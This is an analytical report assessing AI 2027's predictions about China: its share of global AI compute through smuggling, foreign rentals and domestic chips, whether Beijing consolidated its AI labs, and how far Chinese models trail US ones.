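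Most of the difference between the two totals comes from 2025, for which Epoch AI estimates 480,000 H100e and ChinaTalk 312,000. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells, each with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. A single news story can also change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 after it learned of the Supermicro case.

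### About 2M H100e inside China

| Source of compute, through 2025 | Epoch AI (H100e) | ChinaTalk (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | about 400,000 | 460,000 |
| Huawei chips | about 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Other Chinese chips | not counted | 200,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 452,000 |
| Total inside China | about 1.8M | 1.8M |
| Rented abroad | not counted | 1.03M |

ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's totals for chips inside China agree partly by coincidence, because ChinaTalk counts more Chinese chips but estimates less smuggling. Their Huawei figures agree because ChinaTalk took them from Epoch AI. Adding the smaller Chinese designers' chips to Epoch AI's figures gives about 2M H100e.

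Smuggled chips do not increase the world total, because Nvidia had already sold them to someone else. The world had 20M H100e, so China's share was about 9% without the smaller designers and 10% with them. China had about 1.6M H100e (8%) if smuggling was at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and 2.9M (14%) if it was at the top.

An official Chinese figure is similar. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. An H100 performs about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers, so the figure is equivalent to about 1.6M H100e if it is for 16-bit operations, or half that if it is for 8-bit operations.

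*Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's future in AI, gives China a higher share of 11.5%, measured by the electricity that chips use. This is close to AI 2027's 12%, but the two figures aren't comparable because they measure different things. In H100e, *Europe 2031* puts China's share at about 5%, using the same Epoch AI data.

Chinese chips need more power than American chips for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia provides about 81,000 H100e from 170 megawatts, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, is 864 H100e per megawatt. *Europe 2031* prefers to measure shares in power because that is useful for planning electricity grids, but AI 2027's prediction is about compute.

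### How smuggled servers reach China

In the largest schemes, a company outside China orders servers as if for its own use, and brokers send them to China. US prosecutors accuse the Supermicro employees of selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to one such company. According to the indictment, the buyer had nowhere to store or use so many servers, and most of them went to China through a network of brokers. Epoch AI notes that the prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025. BIS had stopped shipments to the buyer long before the public learned of the case.

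Megaspeed is different because it runs data centers. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from 2023 to late 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 were mostly Blackwells and amount to 111,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed belongs to a web of owners who may have ties to China. If the missing chips are still in Southeast Asia, Chinese customers could be renting them, and the chips would belong in a different row of the table above.

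Few of the cases have led to convictions. In one that did, the plea deal of the company Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China, less than 1% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list.

Malaysia is a convenient transit country because it has a large data center industry of its own, so a big order of servers does not look odd. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the US government had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the Americans wanted to be sure that servers reached their intended data centers and did not "suddenly move to another ship".

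Customs records point to the same route. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. There would be a gap like this if exporters didn't declare the servers to Malaysian customs or described them as something else. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling.

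The gap does not prove that the servers held restricted chips, and Epoch AI calls it only "consistent with" smuggling. Trading partners' statistics often disagree, for example when goods pass through a port in a third country and the exporter reports that country as the destination.

Shipping documents that name the chips show much less. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. That is enough money to buy roughly 500 H100s. C4ADS considers the total almost certainly too low because it could search only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named.

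Dealers hardly need to hide restricted chips once they reach China, because selling them there is legal. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers online, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have restricted chips. One dealer described a single order for 2,000 chips. Business grew when the United States banned the H20 in April 2025. The Financial Times reported sales of more than $1 billion over the next three months, almost $400 million by one dealer. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B200 was the most popular chip and the easiest to find.

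### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies could use the same chips legally by renting them in another country. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion to rent 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud company. Those chips provide about 37,500 H100e of compute, nearly half as much as the Horinger data center. Many Chinese customers reserve capacity for five to seven years, so much of it is effectively theirs.

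Training models abroad does not require a fast connection to China. Fortune (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and take them home. Their employer had done this before, with a subsidiary in Singapore signing the rental agreement. When Singapore began to look more closely at AI exports, the Malaysian data center asked the employer to register a company in Malaysia instead, according to Tom's Hardware.

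Cloud companies do not disclose how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones and got no figures. It therefore added up the likely sizes of the data centers it knows about, then multiplied the total to account for the ones it doesn't. The resulting estimate is 1.03M H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest known data center is one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

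*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9M H100e. The lower limit comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it. For the upper limit, she started with the world's 20M H100e and subtracted chips in China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, and chips that American AI labs were using. China would be renting the full 9M only if nobody else was renting any.

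King calculated that even the lower limit would increase China's compute by more than 60%. This is true only if China's existing compute is counted as legal imports and Huawei's chips. If smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers are also counted, 670,000 H100e would add a third to the compute inside China, and ChinaTalk's 1.03M would add half.

ChinaTalk estimates that China has 2.8M H100e including rentals, with a 90% interval of 1.8M to 4.8M. It calls this about an eighth of the world's compute, though 2.8M out of 20M is 14%. ChinaTalk also published a second figure by Nick Corvino, who estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models. He also got 2.8M, without having seen the first figure. He described his method as less precise than the first and warned that both could be wrong by the same amount.

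The 14% matches Dean's estimate for China's use of compute at the end of 2024, but the breakdown differs. In his estimate, chips that Chinese internet companies owned made up 9 of the 14 percentage points. A year later, all Chinese companies owned only about 6% through legal purchases and domestic production, while smuggling provided 2 or 3% and renting about 5%. Dean overestimated what Chinese companies could own legally and underestimated how much they would get through smuggling and renting.

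ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. The delays should not matter much when a whole run takes place in one data center, and the engineers who carried their data on hard drives avoided them. Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad may be a greater obstacle. BIS's remote-access rule will be another from February 2027, when existing data centers will need licences to continue.

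### AI 2027's three supply lines

AI 2027 expected China to add 1.5M H100e between mid-2025 and mid-2026, doubling its stock to 3M. The totals above also include chips from earlier years, so only the additions in those twelve months can be compared with its three sources of supply.

| Added from mid-2025 to mid-2026 | AI 2027 (H100e) | Estimate from later evidence (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 800,000 | 800,000 to 950,000 |
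| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 240,000 to 480,000 |
| Legal imports | 250,000 | close to zero |
| Total | 1.5M | 1.0M to 1.4M |

The range for smuggling is based on Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 H100e for 2025, or about 240,000 for half a year. There is no similar estimate for 2026, so the lower figure assumes that smuggling stopped at the end of 2025 and the higher one assumes that it continued at the same rate. Epoch AI thought smuggling might have slowed, because investigators had disrupted several large operations.

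AI 2027's figure of 450,000 H100e is within this range, but AI 2027 assumed fewer and more powerful chips, 60,000 GB300s at 7.5 H100e each. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips in 2025, averaging 1.7 H100e each, and that many of them were H100s and H200s.

Most of the shortfall was in legal imports. The US ban stopped sales of the H20, and Beijing then kept out both the H20 and the H200. Another forecast also overestimated legal imports. It put China's new compute in 2026 at about 800,000 H100e (counting a B300 as 2.5 H100e), with 60% from legal H200s and 25% from Huawei. That 60% equals 480,000 H200s, but Nvidia's revenue from China up to late October could account for at most about 89,000. The forecast also included only 200,000 H100e from Huawei, because of the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, while Epoch AI expects 880,000. China could therefore add more compute in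 2026 than the forecast predicted, even if it gets hardly any H200s.

Chinese factories would have added about 550,000 H100e in the first half of 2026 to the 2M estimated for the end of 2025, and smugglers may have added up to 240,000. China would then have had 2.6M to 2.8M H100e in mid-2026, about 10% less than AI 2027's 3M. The uncertainty about earlier smuggling is larger than this difference. The total could be as low as 2.2M or as high as about 4M at the ends of Epoch AI's interval.

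### Why China's share fell below 12%

The world's stock of AI chips grew faster than AI 2027 predicted. Dean forecast 18M H100e at the end of 2025, and the actual total was about 20M. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the whole stock grew at that rate, it reached about 32M in mid-2026, compared with the 27M to 29M that Dean's forecast implied.

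China's 2.6M to 2.8M would be 8 or 9% of that. Even 3M would have been 9%, and a 12% share would have required 3.8M. So AI 2027 was closer on the number of chips in China than on China's share.

The rest of the world was adding chips quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI processors, shipped about 2M H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is as much computing power as all of China had at the end of 2025.

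A newer count using a different method gives a similar share. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to trace where chips had gone. It found that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The count may include some smuggled chips, because Chinese customs recorded server imports that Malaysia did not report as exports.

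Including rented chips brings China closer to the forecast. If Chinese companies were still renting about 1M H100e in mid-2026, they could use a total of 3.6M to 3.8M, or 11 to 12% of the world's total. They were probably renting more by then, because data centers in Southeast Asia were still expanding. But the comparable figure is Dean's 13 or 14%, which also includes rentals.

The share of the world's AI compute inside China was probably still falling at the end of the year. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 50M H100e by the end of 2026, compared with the 40M that Dean expected. Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and the few H200s delivered would bring the stock inside China to between 3.2M and 3.7M H100e, or 6 to 7% of the total. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would add only about one percentage point if Beijing let them in.

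## Whether China merged its AI companies and computing power

China had nearly as many chips in mid-2026 as AI 2027 predicted, but the scenario also makes a larger claim about who controls them. In the scenario, China's leader has long distrusted software companies and tried to avoid a big push on AI. In mid-2026 he gives in to hawks in the Communist Party and begins to nationalize AI research. This account contains at least six claims that could be true or false independently, and two of them are predictions for 2027.

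| Claim | When it happens in AI 2027 | What outsiders could look for |
|---|---|---|
| China's leader decides to nationalize AI research | Mid-2026 | A plan or order that puts one national project first |
| Companies have to share their research | Mid-2026 | Competitors using each other's unpublished methods |
| One company leads the others | Over the year to mid-2027 | Other labs no longer raising money or releasing their own best models |
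| The collective uses almost half of China's compute | Mid-2026 | Companies handing over chips or data centers |
| One site at Tianwan receives most new chips | Over 80% in mid-2026, over 90% by the end of the year | Construction and power lines for a site of a gigawatt or more |
| Researchers live and work behind security | Eventually, with the merger complete by mid-2027 | Well-known researchers leaving their employers |

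The public record up to early December 2026 contradicts most of these claims. The last one comes closest to what happened, because the government began to control where leading researchers could travel.

### What the leadership decided

The Chinese government committed itself to AI a year earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario and for a different purpose. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, released AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through science, manufacturing and public administration. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay on Chinese industrial policy, gives the plan's main targets as 70% "deep integration" of AI in six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan does not mention the United States or a race. Both targets concern how widely people use AI, so China could meet them with models well behind the best American ones.

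In January 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and eight other agencies set targets for AI in manufacturing. By 2027 they want three to five general-purpose industrial models in use, along with 1,000 AI agents and 500 demonstration projects in industries such as steel and pharmaceuticals. American Affairs treats these numbers as a guide to Beijing's priorities, because local officials decide the details.

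The National People's Congress approved the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan in March. The plan mentions AI more than 50 times, nearly five times as often as the 2021 plan did. In it, the government promises to carry out AI Plus in full, to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications" and to speed up breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies. The last promise could cover research on much more general systems. But American Affairs concludes that the central government has not yet chosen a single approach, and that nobody has seen what Chinese industrial policy would look like if it did.

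AI 2027 also blamed China's weak position partly on a "lack of government support". This claim was already doubtful when the scenario appeared, because three months earlier Bank of China had announced plans for 1 trillion yuan of funding for the AI industry, from chips to applications.

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai around when the scenario's leader begins his takeover. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, he praised openness and called for early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. One of the newsletter's writers suspected that Xi was mainly trying to please foreigners, as he thought Xi had done at Davos in 2017. Xi could have privately decided to nationalize the companies and still given this speech, so it is weaker evidence than what the government paid for and what the companies did.

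### Adoption or general AI

Many observers think Beijing wants AI mainly as a tool for the whole economy. American Affairs traces the idea to Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese scientist and investor, who compared AI to electricity in a popular 2018 book. He argued that once researchers have made the breakthrough, the gains go to the many engineers who find uses for it. *China's AI takes off* (2026), a briefing from the National University of Singapore, likewise describes Chinese policy as treating AI as "general-purpose infrastructure". It links this to China's slowing growth, which the government hopes to offset by raising productivity.

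Others think Beijing has pursued general AI all along. Johnson (2025), writing in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, points out that China's 2017 AI development plan listed mathematical models and theory for general AI among its research goals. Xi held a Politburo study session on AI in 2018. The heads of Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), two leading Chinese start-ups, say openly that they want to reach AGI by scaling up language models. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors several times in May 2026 that AGI was his goal too.

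These views are compatible, since a government can fund research on general AI while spending most of its effort on adoption, but they imply different needs for chips. Factories and offices need many computers to run finished models, and these can be spread around the country. Training ever larger models works best with as many chips as possible in one place, so a government that expected to reach AGI soon this way would have a reason to build something like the CDZ.

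A third group of Chinese researchers expects AGI to come from embodied AI, meaning machines such as robots and self-driving cars that learn by acting in the physical world. The new Five-Year Plan mentions embodied AI. Even a leadership set on AGI might therefore put its money into robot factories instead of one large cluster.

The 2017 plan shows that officials were interested in general AI before most people had heard of language models. But listing research topics did not commit anyone to buying a million chips, and Chinese spending since then fits the adoption view better.

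### How central plans spread computing power out

Beijing sets a national goal and leaves provinces and cities to work out how to meet it. Local officials win promotion by producing visible results while in office, so they copy whatever has worked elsewhere and try to outbid each other. Central funding adds to the pressure because provinces are usually expected to contribute their own money alongside the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Officials who have spent local money want the companies and data centers to be in their own area.

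Computing vouchers are an example of this. In December 2023 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, encouraged local governments to subsidize companies that rent computing power. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Chengdu and others now offer vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60% of the cost. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million. The city of Beijing pays back 40% of the cost of Chinese-made computing and 30% of the cost of foreign computing.

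Even Hangzhou's largest voucher would cover only about 1% of a $100 million training run. The vouchers mostly help smaller companies and draw them to data centers in many cities.

The central government exerts more control over the physical computing network. Since 2022, its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program has directed demand for computing from the crowded coast to inland provinces with cheap power, through eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centers. For example, a start-up in Shanghai can train a model on machines in Inner Mongolia. American Affairs describes the program as the clearest case of Beijing overriding local competition, because it pushes provinces to specialize.

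This national computing network helps many customers rent capacity in many places, whereas the collective in AI 2027 pools compute by taking capacity away from most users and giving it to one lab. The network's hubs are also far apart, which makes them a poor substitute for a single large site in a big training run.

Guizhou, a mountainous province in the southwest, gives an idea of the scale. It has no leading AI company, but it has cheap hydroelectric power and more than 50 data centers used by companies such as Huawei, Tencent and Baidu. Its total computing power was due to reach 190 exaflops in 2026. American Affairs equates this to 47,000 H100s, which assumes about four petaflops per H100, the chip's highest rating for low-precision work. At one petaflop per H100, its rating for 16-bit numbers, the total would equal 190,000 H100s. On these estimates, Guizhou would have between 2% and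 7% of China's computing power, spread over dozens of buildings.

Xi has complained about the duplication. "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" he asked in July 2025, naming AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. He wanted fewer provinces to copy each other, which is different from wanting one national site. Such copying had earlier produced too many makers of solar panels and electric cars.

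China's state-backed laboratories are the closest equivalent to the research collective in AI 2027. Zhejiang Lab, founded in 2017, is a joint venture of the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba. Others include Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and a national AI laboratory in Shanghai. These laboratories give the state a direct role in research, but they work alongside the private companies.

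### DeepSeek's money and its competitors

Chinese companies were still getting their chips separately in late 2026. Several received small batches of H200s, and some also rented Nvidia chips abroad under their own contracts. This doesn't fit AI 2027's prediction that China would send four-fifths of new chips to one site.

In 2026, DeepSeek, the real company that most resembles DeepCent, raised money from outside investors for the first time. It raised about 51 billion yuan in June, including about 20 billion from Liang himself. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), a report on a Hangzhou news site, says a second round raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion) at a valuation of 615.5 billion. The second round raised double its original target, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). Together, the two rounds raised more than two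 and a half times the starting capital of the National AI Industry Investment Fund.

The state's role in this grew over the year. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the new investors, along with Tencent and the battery maker CATL. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined the round.

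But these investors' money went into a holding partnership that owns about 17% of DeepSeek, and 郑 reported that it gives them no voting rights. The first round worked the same way, except for the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which put in about 980 million yuan. A luggage maker's stock-exchange filing valued DeepSeek at 351 billion yuan in that round, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). If the fund paid the same price, it bought about 0.3% of the company, and the second round reduced that to a little over 0.2%.

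A stake that small gives the government almost no power as a shareholder, but it could give officials closer access to the company. One of ChinaTalk's writers expects more minority stakes and "golden shares", which are small holdings with special rights. The two telephone companies also build data centers, so they could supply DeepSeek with compute as well as money. If they reserved those data centers for DeepSeek, it would look more like DeepCent.

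DeepSeek has also hired CITIC Securities to prepare for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. A listed company has to publish its accounts, which would make it harder for DeepSeek to be the center of a secret national project.

The government's main leverage over DeepSeek is its control of chip imports. At Nvidia's price for Chinese customers, money from the second round would buy more than 580,000 H200s, close to the number waiting in Hong Kong. Officials could favor one company by choosing who may import chips, without buying or merging anything, but in 2026 they divided small quantities among several companies.

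DeepSeek's competitors kept releasing their own models. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July and Z.ai had already published GLM 5.2, both with open weights. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open. Anyone can study such models, so Chinese labs learn a good deal from each other without being ordered to share. This helps China less than forced sharing would, because companies can keep their training data and unpublished methods to themselves, and American labs can study the same models.

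This exchange may shrink because, according to ChinaTalk, some Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models closed so that they can charge for them. If it does, the government would have more reason to make developers share.

Regulators also did not treat the leading labs as parts of the state. In September, China's internet regulator was looking into whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to the American company Anthropic's model Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relayed a Gizmodo report.

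### Tianwan and the Jiangsu coast

The CDZ is the easiest part of the scenario to check because it has a specific location, the Tianwan nuclear plant on the coast of Jiangsu province, north of Shanghai. In AI 2027's own summary, all of China's new AI chips go there in 2026, and the site holds 10% of the world's AI-relevant compute. The site cannot have held that much, because all the chips in China came to only about 8 or 9% of the world's compute in mid-2026, and the share was falling.

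The full scenario is more modest, with 2M H100e and 2 gigawatts at the site in early 2027. A 2-gigawatt solar farm is under construction at Tianwan. By late October 2026 workers had installed 77% of the panels, according to 新华网's *江苏连云港：中核田湾200万千瓦滩涂光伏示范项目加快推进* (2026), a photo report from the state news agency Xinhua. The finished farm should supply the grid with about 2.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 255 megawatts, which is an eighth of what the CDZ would need.

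A photo report about solar panels is weak evidence about what else might be at Tianwan. But state media photographed the area from a drone and published the pictures, which would be odd if one of the country's most secret sites were next to it.

Other projects in Jiangsu show that computing power is spreading out even within one province. In August 2026 China Telecom agreed to a computing hub in Rudong county with an estimated investment of 30 billion yuan, according to the Nantong government's *Rudong drives growth of green electricity and computing power* (2026). That month the data center company GDS also agreed to build a 300-megawatt AI center in Dongtai, further up the coast, where China Mobile had already agreed to build a computing zone.

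紫牛新闻's *两大算力巨头接连落地，盐城东台向绿色算力枢纽跨越* (2026) explains why companies were choosing such places. Shanghai and other big cities were tightening limits on energy use, so demand for computing was moving outward. The central government had also begun to plan computing and electricity together, and wrote this policy into the new Five-Year Plan. It requires new computing facilities at the national hubs to get at least 80% of their power from green sources. Dongtai has plenty of wind and solar power and is a two-hour drive from Shanghai.

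If the GDS center were as efficient as Huawei's Horinger data center, it would hold the equivalent of roughly 144,000 H100s when full. It would be large by Chinese standards and could train a serious model. But GDS plans to rent it to cloud providers and AI companies, and in 2026 it existed only as a signed contract.

### Travel permits, foreign money and model weights

AI 2027 was more accurate in predicting that the government would want to keep researchers and their knowledge at home. For years, China has limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that China had extended these limits to people working on advanced AI at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek (carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Founders, researchers and executives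 on the government's list now need approval to travel abroad. Officials choose them individually, based on their importance to the country and not just on seniority.

Some AI engineers had previously had to report their travel plans but did not need permission, and in 2025 officials advised leading founders and researchers not to visit the United States. New exit rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 let officials stop people from leaving if they might endanger China's industrial or technological security. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) described the restrictions as sweeping. Two weeks later, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) cited reports that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for a short holiday. Officials stressed that this was not a complete ban, but they expected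 to add more names.

Both the real permits and the secure housing in AI 2027 would make it harder for foreign companies and intelligence agencies to reach Chinese researchers. But the real researchers still work for competing employers. The permits also create a risk that the scenario leaves out, which is that engineers who want an international career may leave China before they are important enough for the list.

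The government also acted against foreign ownership. Meta had bought Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the investigation. It then moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies. These actions keep Chinese AI companies under Chinese ownership, but they don't require the companies to merge.

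China had gone less far in controlling the models themselves. Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models and might bar some from public release. Yet Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month without visible government scrutiny. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk took this as a sign that Beijing was still willing to leave developers alone, though he noted that developers talk to regulators regularly and would probably seek informal approval for a dangerous model.

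### Could China be hiding it?

A government that nationalized AI research might not announce it. Irene Zhang, also of ChinaTalk, points to China's record of secret projects. The program that built its first nuclear weapons and satellite was highly classified in its early years, and some of the researchers could not speak about it for decades. Under Mao, the state built secret cities in the remote west to protect its defense industry. Zhang argues that a model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory. Satellite photos of a data center cannot show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used.

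Her argument works for a small project but is weak for one as large as AI 2027 describes. China probably added between 600,000 and 900,000 H100e in the second half of 2026. Four-fifths of that would be 480,000 to 720,000, which would need 1 to 1.5 gigawatts at Horinger's efficiency. The site would draw six to nine times as much power as Horinger and need substations and cooling equipment to match. Analysts would have trouble missing a site that large, even if they mistook its purpose.

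**Chip orders.** A project of that size would leave most other buyers with very little. Huawei is the largest source of new chips, and its other customers would have to share a fifth of its output. Chinese companies were short of chips in 2026, but American controls and Beijing's import limits are enough to explain the shortage, so it is weak evidence either way. The H200 deliveries are more useful evidence because several companies received similar amounts.

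A smaller project of 100,000 or 200,000 H100e could go unnoticed in the statistics, because the estimate of smuggled chips alone is uncertain by more than 1 million H100e. A secret cluster of that size would need 200 to 420 megawatts and could fit in one ordinary-looking data center or a handful of them. It would be enough for serious military or intelligence work, but only about a tenth of the compute that AI 2027 gives to the DeepCent collective.

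Zhang sees staff as the main difficulty. China has few star AI researchers, they know each other, and many have lived abroad. If a dozen of them stopped publishing and left their companies, their colleagues would talk, so sudden departures are worth watching. By mid-2026, Alibaba's model team, Qwen, had lost so many good people that a ChinaTalk writer no longer counted it among the leading labs. He treated the losses as an ordinary setback for Alibaba. They might point to a merger if those researchers had also vanished from public view.

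Zhang expects the government would take over part of an existing company instead of building a secret laboratory from scratch, because researchers are scarce. ChinaTalk's staff imagined how this might happen once a Chinese lab matches Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed the White House. In their scenario, the state keeps Z.ai's best model for itself and persuades other labs to sign over their computing power, which is close to what AI 2027 describes. Zhang considered this the most likely of three outcomes and gave it a 45% chance. Her three colleagues gave it 10, 15 and 20%, partly because private companies had done so well without the state.

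All four were guessing about the future, and none thought China had already merged its AI companies and computing power. It may soon have occasion to, however. In June 2026 Z.ai's co-founder, Jie Tang, predicted that China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of the year.

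## How far Chinese models trail US ones

AI 2027 put DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain's best models in mid-2026. Outside evaluators who tested the strongest Chinese models of that spring and summer mostly found lags of four to eight months, so the forecast was about right for models that the public could use. But US companies had not released some of their best models to the public, and counting those makes the lag longer.

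### From points to months

The capability lag is the time from when a US model first reaches a given score to when a Chinese model does. A convenient score is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

Dividing a gap in points by the points the best US models gain in a year, then multiplying by 12, gives the gap in months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the gain at about 15 points a year since 2024, so a Chinese model 7.5 points behind is six months behind. The result is approximate because progress is uneven. GPT-5.5 scores 8 points more than GPT-5, a gain that should take a little over six months at that rate, but the models came out eight and a half months apart.

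Percentage gaps are harder to interpret because they don't show how many months China was behind. A model near the top of a test may need a long time to gain the last few points. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June 2026, compared with 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In the same month, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index by the company Artificial Analysis that also combines many tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60, a gap of 15%.

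### Chinese releases since DeepSeek R1

Epoch AI has published ECI scores for most of the important Chinese models up to April 2026. The table compares each with an earlier US model that scored at least as high.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Earlier US model (ECI) | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, May version | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | o1, December 2024 (142.8) | 5.3 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | o3, April 2025 (147.3) | 3.3 |
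| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.6 | o3, April 2025 (147.3) | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 (147.3) | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | 5.7 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 146.6 | o3, April 2025 (147.3) | 9.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (153.5) | 5.0 |

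The lag is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, and it grows until the next one. On 19 April 2026, the best Chinese model in the table was GLM-5.1, which had just about reached the level of GPT-5. GPT-5 was by then more than eight months old. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 the next day, which cut the lag to five months. Differences of a month or two mean little because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for K2.6 is 148 to 159.

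Chinese scores barely rose in the second half of 2025. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, but V3.2 scored less than one point higher than Alibaba's July model. The best US score rose from 147 to 154 over the same period. In September, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office and part of the standards agency NIST, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models and found them behind the best US models. In November, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model yet, but still behind the best US models.

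DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and Epoch AI still had no ECI score for it at the end of May. In its technical paper, DeepSeek compared V4's reasoning with that of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. It estimated that V4 trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

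Z.ai followed with GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. K3 caused the most excitement. In rankings by the evaluator Arena, it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). It also placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the text ranking. Axios based the headline of *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on these results.

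By late September Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, the phone maker Xiaomi had released MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports the Artificial Analysis index scores that Xiaomi presented: 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3. VentureBeat's *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026) reports a score of 39 for V4.1 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5, the best US model on the index that month, scored 58. The Chinese models' scores are lower than GLM-5.2's 51 in June because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests.

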